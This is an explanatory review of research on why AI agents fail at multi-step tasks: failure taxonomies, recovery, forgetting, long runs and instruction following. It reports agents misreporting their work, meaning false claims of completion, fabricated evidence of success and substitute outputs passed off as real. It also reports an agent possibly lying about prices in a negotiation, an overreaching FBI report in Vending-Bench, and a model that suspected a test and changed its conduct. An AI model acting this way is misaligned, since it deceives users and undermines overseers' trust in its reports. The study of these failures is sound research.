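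An automated judge is likely to miss such a fake, because finding it requires opening the file in professional software. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. It accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.25% that people had accepted. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

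Agents were no more likely to fail on projects that took people longer. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, by contrast, success fell as tasks got longer. One possible reason is that each EnterpriseOps-Gym task is a chain of dependent steps, whereas a drawing that takes a freelancer hours may involve work that a model can do in a single step.

### Which failures have lasted since 2024

Some of the problems that Xu and colleagues described remain, although the benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison over time. Agents have become better at choosing whom to ask, but they still fail to follow up. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, placed agents in simulated engineering organisations with 26 colleagues, who held many of the requirements for each piece of software. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a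 colleague put off answering, agents did not ask again.

Better communication alone would not have been enough. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of assignments. When Xuan gave agents all the requirements at the start, two of the models' pass rates on these tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

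Agents also still report work as finished when it isn't. In Xuan's benchmark, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. In AutoBuddy-Bench, it was mainly weaker models that reported success without making any change that counted. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 27.5% of its attempts, nearly twice as often as any other model. GPT-5.5 presented an image as a picture of its 3D model, and the agent in the earlier study renamed a user. Both agents produced a substitute for the part they could not do.

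The best models now overlook requests much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half the tasks in AutoBuddy-Bench, while Claude Opus 5 missed three of 120.

It is less clear whether agents have learned to handle awkward web pages. Most of the newer simulations give them files and software tools, so there are no pop-ups to close. The Center for AI Safety still counts operating graphical software among current agents' weakest skills.

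## Do agents fail because they lack ability or because they misuse what they know?

Agents fail for both reasons, and the record of a run often doesn't show which. In the largest study of the question, agents already had the information they needed in 57.9% of failures and lacked the knowledge or skill in 32.8%. But an agent that doesn't check its assumptions arguably lacks a skill too. Experiments distinguish the two causes better than classifying failed runs does. Telling agents to check their assumptions raises their success rates, so they had some ability they weren't using. Giving them a correct plan helps more, but they still fail many tasks.

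### Labelling 1,184 failures

Zhao and colleagues ran 21 agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, pairing each of seven models with each of three scaffolds. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. The scaffolds were Terminus 2, OpenHands and the lightweight MiniSWE. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 610 passed and 1,184 failed. Together they contained more than 63,000 steps.

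Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run and cited evidence for them. Two people then separately read the whole run, checked the evidence and chose the final labels. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83 for the cause of failure and at least 0.94 for its timing. However, both started from the same draft, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions.

Each failed run has one cause, which describes what triggered the decisive error:

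| Group | Cause | What the agent does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | False premise | Acts on an assumption it has not checked | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | Misinterprets a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | Carries on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
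| | Premature action | Acts before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Missing competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Chooses a reasonable approach but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Meets an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| | Other | Fails in a way that fits no other label | 0.6% |

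Zhao and colleagues call the first group "epistemic" because the agent had the information it needed. They conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they can't do the task.

Misused information was the largest group of failures for all 21 agents, though its share ranged from 44% to 80%. The share did not depend much on the agent's pass rate. GPT-5 in OpenHands had the highest pass rate, 45%, and misused information in 51% of its failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE had the lowest, 19%, and misused information in 57%. The scaffold made a larger difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4's share was 57% in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus 2, although the model had the same knowledge in both. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 75 failed runs, so small differences between agents mean little.

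The choice of runs may also have affected the shares. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and an agent that ran out of time may have been unable to do the task. There is also no label for faulty tests, so any failure that a faulty test caused is counted under another cause.

### A missing program mistaken for a missing permission

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the false premise with a run by Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE. The agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and set rules for who could use it.

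The agent's first command used sudo, which runs another command with administrator rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", meaning the program is not installed, but the agent concluded that it did not have administrator rights.

At step 2 the agent put two commands on one line. The first created the folder without sudo, and the second used sudo to create a group of users. The agent joined them with "&&", which runs the second command only if the first succeeds. The reply was again that sudo could not be found, so the second command had run. This means the first had succeeded and the folder now existed. But at step 3 the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create the folder, and it tried another location, where the same thing happened. It eventually created the folder in the wrong place, inside its own home directory, then gave it the correct access rules and checked them.

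The agent's home directory was /root, which belongs to the administrator account. The agent had full rights throughout and didn't need sudo. One short command would have shown which account it was using.

The label "false premise" fits this run, but so does "output misreading", since the agent misunderstood an error message. Both labels belong to the misused information group. A labeller could also argue that the agent did not understand what "not found" or "&&" implied and choose "knowledge gap", which would move the run to missing competence. Gemini 2.5 Pro could probably have explained both if asked, which favours the original label, but we can't be certain from the run alone.

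### When a failing run goes wrong

Zhao and colleagues also marked the decisive error, the lock-in and the first visible sign of the error in each failed run. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and reached lock-in by about step 12. In runs where the error became visible at all, the first sign appeared at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

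Agents usually had less time to recover than those medians suggest. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, and the median gap between the two was one step. But 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The website built outside its repository is a fairly extreme case, with 17 steps between lock-in and the first error message.

Lock-in is judged in hindsight, and some of these runs might have recovered on another try, as restarted runs sometimes did in the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis used.

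Another test by Zhao and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether these errors are simple slips. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor, showing it the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which failed, and asking whether each run had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it found only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

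When the monitor had the requirements, it detected 32% of the failures caused by false premises and 30% of those caused by gaps in capability. If false premises were mostly careless mistakes, a monitor checking for errors should have noticed them more easily than gaps in capability. The similar rates suggest that having the information available did not make false premises obvious, although the monitor may miss the same kinds of errors as the agents.

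### Recovering from an error

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. These recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12.

Signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent acted on at least one such sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it.

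Part of this gap comes from the counting method. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first sign of the decisive error often appears after lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. A fairer comparison would include only signs that appeared early enough to be useful.

Most agents kept working after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent mainly did from then on:

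| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but failed to find the cause. Finding the cause is a skill, so this failure suggests a lack of ability, even if the original error came from misusing information. Repeating the same approach is harder to interpret, because the agent may have had no other idea or may not have realised that it needed one.

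### Is failing to check an assumption a lack of skill?

Failing to doubt a wrong assumption is clearly a competence failure in one sense, because knowing which assumptions to doubt is much of what separates an experienced system administrator from a beginner. A supervisor would blame inexperience if a beginner built a website in the wrong folder, even with all the necessary information on the screen. If a competence failure is any failure that more knowledge or skill would have prevented, most of the 57.9% are competence failures as well.

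Zhao and colleagues use "competence" more narrowly, for cases where the agent did not know something or could not carry out its plan. That distinction is still useful to a developer because the two kinds of failure may need different fixes. An agent that can check its assumptions but usually doesn't might need only a better instruction or a scaffold that makes it check, while one that can't tell what to check probably needs further training.

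Several experiments could separate the two:

- Run the same agent on the same task many times. If it makes the check on some attempts, it has the ability and uses it inconsistently.
- Ask the model about the relevant fact separately, for example what "sudo: not found" means. A correct answer would rule out a simple gap in knowledge.
- Tell the agent to check its assumptions without saying what it will find. If it then succeeds, it was able to check all along.
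- Give the agent the missing fact or a correct plan. If it still fails, the difficulty lies in carrying out the work.

Zhao and colleagues had only one run for each agent and task, and they did not rerun any task with something changed. Their labels therefore show what information was available to the agent, but not whether the agent could use it. ShellBench repeated its tasks, and its best model sometimes failed a task on one attempt and completed it on another. Other researchers have tried the last two experiments.

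### Telling agents to check

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 failed runs of GPT-5 mini from AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, and 30 from ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands. They checked whether the agent had the information it needed when it took the action that went wrong.

| | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked up the information | 11 | 8 |
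| It had seen the information but overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

In one AppWorld task, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from several apps. The agent deleted it from one app and assumed that no other app had stored it. This would probably count as a false premise in Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy. An agent that had opened the second app and missed the card would also have misused information, but it would need a different remedy because it had already looked.

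Jiang and colleagues then tried to prevent both problems. In their system, a second agent checks the first agent's work whenever it is about to make a change, such as placing an order or deleting a file. The second agent searches the run so far for relevant facts and looks up any that are missing, without making changes itself. If the facts conflict with the proposed action, it blocks the action and shows the first agent the evidence.

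The share of AppWorld tasks completed rose for all three models:

| Model | Standard tasks, before and after | Harder tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% |

The second agent does extra work, so these gains don't come from a reminder alone. But Jiang and colleagues also tested a short instruction by itself. They told GPT-5 mini to inspect what was there instead of acting on assumed values, and gave it no facts about any particular task. Success rose from 63.7% to 69.6% on the standard tasks and from 42.0% to 54.2% on the harder ones. GPT-5 mini could evidently make many of these checks but had not been making them.

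Other kinds of extra effort did not help. When the agent criticised and revised its own proposed actions, its success rate fell slightly, to 60.1% and 40.1%. Jiang and colleagues often saw it reject sound actions because of mistaken beliefs about the apps. Telling the agent to explore the apps before starting also lowered the score slightly when this was done on its own. Checking helped most when it produced a fact relevant to the next action.

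The agent still left nearly half of the harder tasks unfinished with the short instruction, and more than a third with the full system. It may have lacked the ability to finish them, or it may have checked the wrong thing.

### Giving agents a correct plan

Malay and colleagues went further and gave agents step-by-step plans. The human experts who created the tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym had written a plan for each one, explaining which company policy governs each action and why the order matters. The policies were already in the agent's instructions, so the plans partly directed its attention to information it had. They also gave the agent much of the reasoning it would otherwise have had to do, such as working out how to find a customer's missing email address.

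Three weaker models received these plans in the three areas the researchers considered most difficult: customer service, IT support and human resources. Their success rates rose by 14 to 35 percentage points. Kimi K2, for example, went from 7.1% to 42.2% in customer service.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same kinds of tasks in three ways: working as usual, writing its own plan before starting, and following the expert's plan.

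| | No separate plan | Its own plan | An expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| IT support | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Human resources | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The model received no outside information when it wrote its own plan, so the resulting gain came from ability it already had. In each area, this gain was between a quarter and a third of the gain from the expert's plan. The remaining difference could come from the model's weaker planning or from facts the expert supplied, and the experiment can't separate the two. Testing a plan that only listed the relevant policies, without saying what to do about them, would help.

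Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that models of any size can follow a good plan fairly well. Their results only partly support the second claim. With expert plans, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did about as well as the much larger Kimi K2. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.7% of customer-service tasks with those plans, while the three weaker models completed 34% to 42%. Even Claude failed two thirds of the IT tasks when given a correct plan. Models therefore also have trouble carrying out the steps accurately, and weaker models have more trouble.

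The amount of reasoning also matters. Malay and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. From low to high, its success rate rose from 8.6% to 41.0% on file-storage tasks and from zero to 16.3% on human resources tasks. The model's training was the same at every setting, so a labeller who saw only the low-setting runs might have blamed missing ability for failures that more reasoning would have prevented. In IT support, however, success reached 6.1% at the medium setting and rose no further.

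### Where ability is still missing in late 2026

All these experiments used models older than today's best. Some agent has since solved every task in the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, so Zhao and colleagues' shares may no longer hold. Most newer results don't sort agents' failures by cause, but they do show some remaining weaknesses.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) asked a similar question about elementary tasks. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. Each question needs a single answer and no tools, so the test measures models rather than agents.

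The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In four tries, they solved every family of question versions at least once, but they were right all four times in only 85.8% of families on average. Small random slips could explain most of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). These results suggest that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently. They don't prove it, because a model that solves one version of a question can't necessarily solve the others.

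Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text, which suggests the models lacked the ability, since more reasoning should reduce careless mistakes. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five mid-2026 models had failed at least once, so the 73% describes known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

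*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports more consistent errors on a visual benchmark from the AI company Elorian. One question is whether two more books would fit on a pictured library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts. In at least four of the published examples, all three models gave the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the question didn't help, as one would expect if the models lack the ability. The published examples were presumably chosen to be striking, so they don't show how common such errors are.

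Models are not weak at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions that required judging a distance, compared with 71.3% for people. The people and the model had different sets of questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Weak perception matters most when agents work with screens or drawings. It may partly explain why the Center for AI Safety found them poor at using graphical software.

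Ability also varies between kinds of technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its own agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate between August and mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

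The gap between the two rates suggests that task-specific knowledge or skill still matters, because the rates might be closer if agents failed mainly from a general habit of not checking. But serving code may also involve more steps where an unchecked assumption can cause a failure, and it may be harder to test before use. The estimates don't include the causes of the failures.

Success rates also rose on longer tasks. From March to October, they increased from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of the increase could be due to better delegation, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

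## How often do agents lose track of earlier information?

Researchers rarely label a failure as forgetting. Lost conversation history makes up only 2.8% of the labels in the MAST collection. Failing to use information is much more common. In 30 of the 60 failed runs that Jiang and colleagues sampled, the agent had seen the fact it needed but overlooked it. The strongest models of 2026 can run a simulated business for a year without breaking down, although models still misremember details such as prices.

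### Four ways to lose a fact

A language model has no memory of a run apart from the text it receives at each step. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long runs can produce more text than fits in the window, so the scaffold has to select what the model receives.

Suppose a customer tells an agent at step 3 that a new laptop must cost less than $900. The agent could lose this fact in four ways:

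- **Cut off:** the scaffold drops the oldest messages, including the one with the price limit.
- **Compressed:** the scaffold replaces old messages with a summary that mentions the laptop but omits the limit.
- **Buried:** the message is still there, but among so many product listings that the model no longer picks it out reliably.
- **Present but not used:** the message is there and easy to find, but the agent orders a $1,100 laptop anyway.

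Someone reading the trajectory can tell that the scaffold cut a fact from the context or left it out of a summary only if the log records the model's exact input at each step. A log of the whole conversation can make a fact look available to the model after the scaffold has removed it.

The record of a run looks the same whether the agent lost a fact among the surrounding text or simply failed to use it. To tell which happened, a researcher could rerun the step without the product listings. If the agent then kept to the limit, the surrounding text probably caused the original failure.

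### The arithmetic of long runs

Long runs would fail more often than short ones even if agents never lost any information. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the run, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

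number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising that accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula is misleading as a forecast because it leaves out recovery from errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Zhao and colleagues found that agents commonly recover.

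It also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If half of the runs had no errors and the other half had a 2% chance of error at each step, the average error rate would still be 1%, but about 57% of 100-step runs would succeed. Errors can also make further errors more likely, which reduces the chance of recovery.

Albayaydh and colleagues report that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. That doesn't show whether errors influence one another, because independent errors would also produce a nonlinear pattern. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

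### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues used a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its attempts to contain an error.

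Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Errors carried forward in the total did not cause this drop, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

The decline could come from the growing amount of text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length contributed to the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

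Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models learn to produce the text most likely to follow what they have read, which may be another wrong answer after a series of wrong answers.

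This is stronger evidence than a label on a failed run, because the researchers changed only the errors and saw the effect.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding older turns also helped models that don't reason, but only because the latest total contained everything they needed. If an agent depended on a requirement from forty steps earlier, hiding older turns would remove it. Telling models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

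Reasoning also let models do far more work in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed on lists of more than six words.

It is less certain how often self-conditioning causes real agents to fail. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that Zhu and colleagues had labelled, and estimated that the following shares resembled it:

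- about 20% on GAIA, a set of research questions
- 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop
- 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld

They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or planned badly because of them. An agent that cannot do a task would also repeat its mistakes, so these figures may be too high. To check, researchers would have to remove the errors from the agents' histories, as in the adding task.

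### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Agents that work with people often receive a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects models. One of their 600 instructions is a maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other details over several messages.

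Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original text, a list of all the pieces in one message, and one piece per message. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total. Models scored on average 39% lower with one piece per message than with the original text. With the list, they scored about 95% as high as with the original text, so rewording the instructions had little effect.

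Repeated tests also showed that the models could often still solve a problem when the pieces of the instruction came separately, but much less reliably. Their near-best score on an instruction (the 90th percentile) fell by an average of 16%, while the gap between their near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Laban and colleagues then tested whether reminders would help. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the six kinds of task:

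| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original text in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the full list of the user's details in the last message recovered about half of the loss, though it also gave the models an extra attempt. Both models still scored at least 14 points lower than when they received the same list without the earlier conversation. Forgetting the details can't explain that gap, because the last message contained all of them.

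The rest of the loss probably comes from the models' own earlier answers. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer before they have all the details, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on what they wrote. This resembles self-conditioning, but reasoning did not prevent it, since OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models.

One possible reason for the difference is that the model can safely ignore all its earlier answers in the adding task except the latest total. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the model has to combine details from several messages and separate them from its own guesses. Reasoning models also wrote answers about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

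These results apply most directly to agents that learn what the user wants as they go, such as customer-service agents. On most of the benchmarks in earlier sections, the agent gets the whole task at the start. The models Laban and colleagues tested are now old. The strongest were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep a simulated vending machine business going over a long run. An agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods by email, stocked the machine and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save facts in a notepad and two databases.

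Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once reached $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it started with.

Many breakdowns began when an agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, although the goods would only arrive later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but agents often looked for a more serious explanation. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had collapsed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

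A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later it found that it had tried to stock the machine before the delivery email arrived, and it resumed selling.

Backlund and Petersson examined whether too much text caused these breakdowns. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000, which suggests that extra text can hurt performance. But across nine models, the day sales stopped was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the day the history reached its limit. The researchers conclude that growing input can't be the only cause, because the input stops growing once the history reaches that limit.

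Their comparison provides less evidence about information that was cut off. The scaffold starts dropping old messages only when the history is full, and seven of the nine models, on average, stopped selling after that. Notes could have replaced the missing messages, but Sonnet wrote a summary in its notepad every day and never read it back. Still, cut-off messages probably don't explain the run that ended with the FBI. That run went wrong within about 18 simulated days, while Sonnet's history took an average of 51 days to fill.

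### What newer models do over a simulated year

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder successor to its original *Vending-Bench*, lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and includes suppliers that overcharge or go out of business. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders.

The leading models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from the better note-taking tools rather than the models.

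Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what Astra made. The gap seems to come more from weak business skills than from forgetting, since the leading agents differ from the rest in how well they find good suppliers and negotiate prices. A final balance alone can't show the cause of the gap, so *AutoVend* (2026), a test with several vending sites, also measures separate parts of the operation.

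An agent can do poorly without losing information. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th at running a vending machine for a year. The model suspected that it was being tested and recalled details from the original Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed only small orders and bargained weakly.

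Smaller lapses remain common. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models misremember prices all the time. It therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the agent's context window at the time, or if the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

This rule excludes facts that the scaffold had cut off, but not facts that were present but overlooked. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. It may have been lying to get a better deal, or it may have confused the price it requested with the price it paid. Another case is clearer because the agent's reasoning shows it calculating lower prices before presenting them as a previous supplier's.

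### Why so few failures count as forgetting

MAST's label for lost conversation history mostly applies to forgetting that an annotator can see, such as when an agent asks for an address the user has just given.

Forgetting can also appear under other labels. An agent that forgets the result of a search may run it again, which an annotator would record as step repetition. An agent that forgets a requirement may leave it out, which counts as disobeying the task specification. Together with lost history, these two labels make up about 30% of MAST's labels. That is far too high as an estimate of forgetting, since agents often have good reasons to repeat a step and may have misunderstood a requirement from the start.

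Zhao and colleagues likewise use a single label for requirements that an agent ignored or forgot, and it is often impossible to tell from a trajectory which happened.

Such omissions are hard to notice. When Zhao and colleagues gave their monitor unfinished runs and only the name of the task, it detected 3% of the failures caused by neglected requirements. When they also gave it the main requirements, it detected 22%. An agent that has forgotten a requirement can still produce work that looks sensible, so the monitor could rarely detect the omission without the requirements to check against.

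Jiang and colleagues counted more cases because they looked for the needed fact earlier in each run, even when the agent showed no sign of having forgotten it. But their sample was small, and the share in ALFWorld was twice that in AppWorld, so their count is weak evidence about agents in general.

Reminders would measure more directly how often agents lose track of information. Researchers could restart failed runs as Canale and Soulis did, but repeat a fact from earlier in the run instead of correcting the agent's action. If restarting with the reminder worked better than restarting without it, the agent had probably lost track of the fact. If the reminder made no difference, the agent may have been unable to use the fact.

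## How often do agents misread or disregard their instructions?

Agents seldom misunderstand what a user wants. More often they understand the request but skip or violate part of it, or they go ahead without a detail they should have asked for. In one set of 170 failed runs, these three problems accounted for 44% of failures, but the share ranged from 27% to 69% depending on the kind of work. Agents also struggle to follow long sets of rules. In a 2026 test with company handbooks, the best model met every requirement in only 36% of its attempts.

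### Four failures that can look alike

Suppose a manager asks an agent to refund customers for last week's outage, and the company handbook requires the finance director's approval for any refund over $500. The agent might misunderstand the request and refund everyone with an account, including people who never lost service. It might find that nobody has set the refund amount and choose one without asking. It might read the approval rule and still pay a $900 refund without approval. Or it might correctly hold that refund, then pay it when a sales manager with no authority over refunds emails to say it is urgent.

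These failures need different remedies. Clearer wording could prevent the misunderstanding but would do little to stop an agent that interprets the rule correctly and still breaks it. The company might then need software that blocks the payment until someone records an approval. An agent that lacks the amount needs someone it can ask, and has to recognise that it should ask.

Barke and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions to help their labellers tell such cases apart. An agent has misunderstood the request if its plan serves a different goal from the user's. A detail is missing if the agent needed it, could not have found it anywhere in the run so far, and didn't ask for it. An agent has failed to follow instructions if it had the right goal and all the information but still skipped, reordered or added a step. The list has no separate label for a later request that displaces a standing rule,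 so such a run would probably count as a failure to follow instructions, as would one in which the agent forgot the rule.

### Nine causes in four settings

Barke and colleagues gave each of their 170 failed runs one label, for its decisive error. The runs came from tau-bench's simulated shop, Flash's work on cloud services, Magentic-One and a mix of other collections. The last column of the table combines these four sources.

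| Cause | Shop (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Mixed (45) | All (170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 31% |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 24% |
| Request lacked a necessary detail | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Invented or altered information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 10% |
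| Misunderstood the request | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 8% |
| Blocked by a safety filter or website | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% | 6% |
| Connection or service failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 5% |
| No tool for the requested action | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The most common cause varies by setting. In the shop, it was a request that lacked a necessary detail, a problem that never occurred in Magentic-One. Misread tool output ranked first in Magentic-One and Flash, tied for first in the mixed collection, and tied for second in the shop.

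Much of this difference probably comes from how the agents get their tasks. A shop customer reveals what they want over a conversation, so the agent often has to ask for an order number or a choice of item. Magentic-One's agents get a research question at the start and then work on the web, where they run into login pages and other blocks that a shop agent never sees. The settings also use different models and agent designs, so the kind of work may not explain the whole difference. The shop runs all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

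A general percentage therefore depends heavily on which runs the researchers collected. Missing details caused 12% of all 170 failures. If Barke and colleagues had collected three times as many failed shop runs, with the same share caused by missing details, that figure would have been 19%, even though no agent behaved differently. Figures for single settings are more meaningful but less precise. With only 39 shop runs, the observed 33.3% is compatible with a true share of about 20% to 50%. Even so, the difference between 13 of 39 shop runs and none of 44 Magentic-One runs is too large to be chance.

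Two of the labels also cover more than their names suggest. Some of the missing details may come from the benchmark, since Cuadron and colleagues found that nearly half of the shop instructions left out something necessary. The label "did not follow instructions" can also include an agent that tried and failed. In one Magentic-One run, the web-browsing agent could not download a PDF and search it, and the annotators recorded this as an instruction it had not followed.

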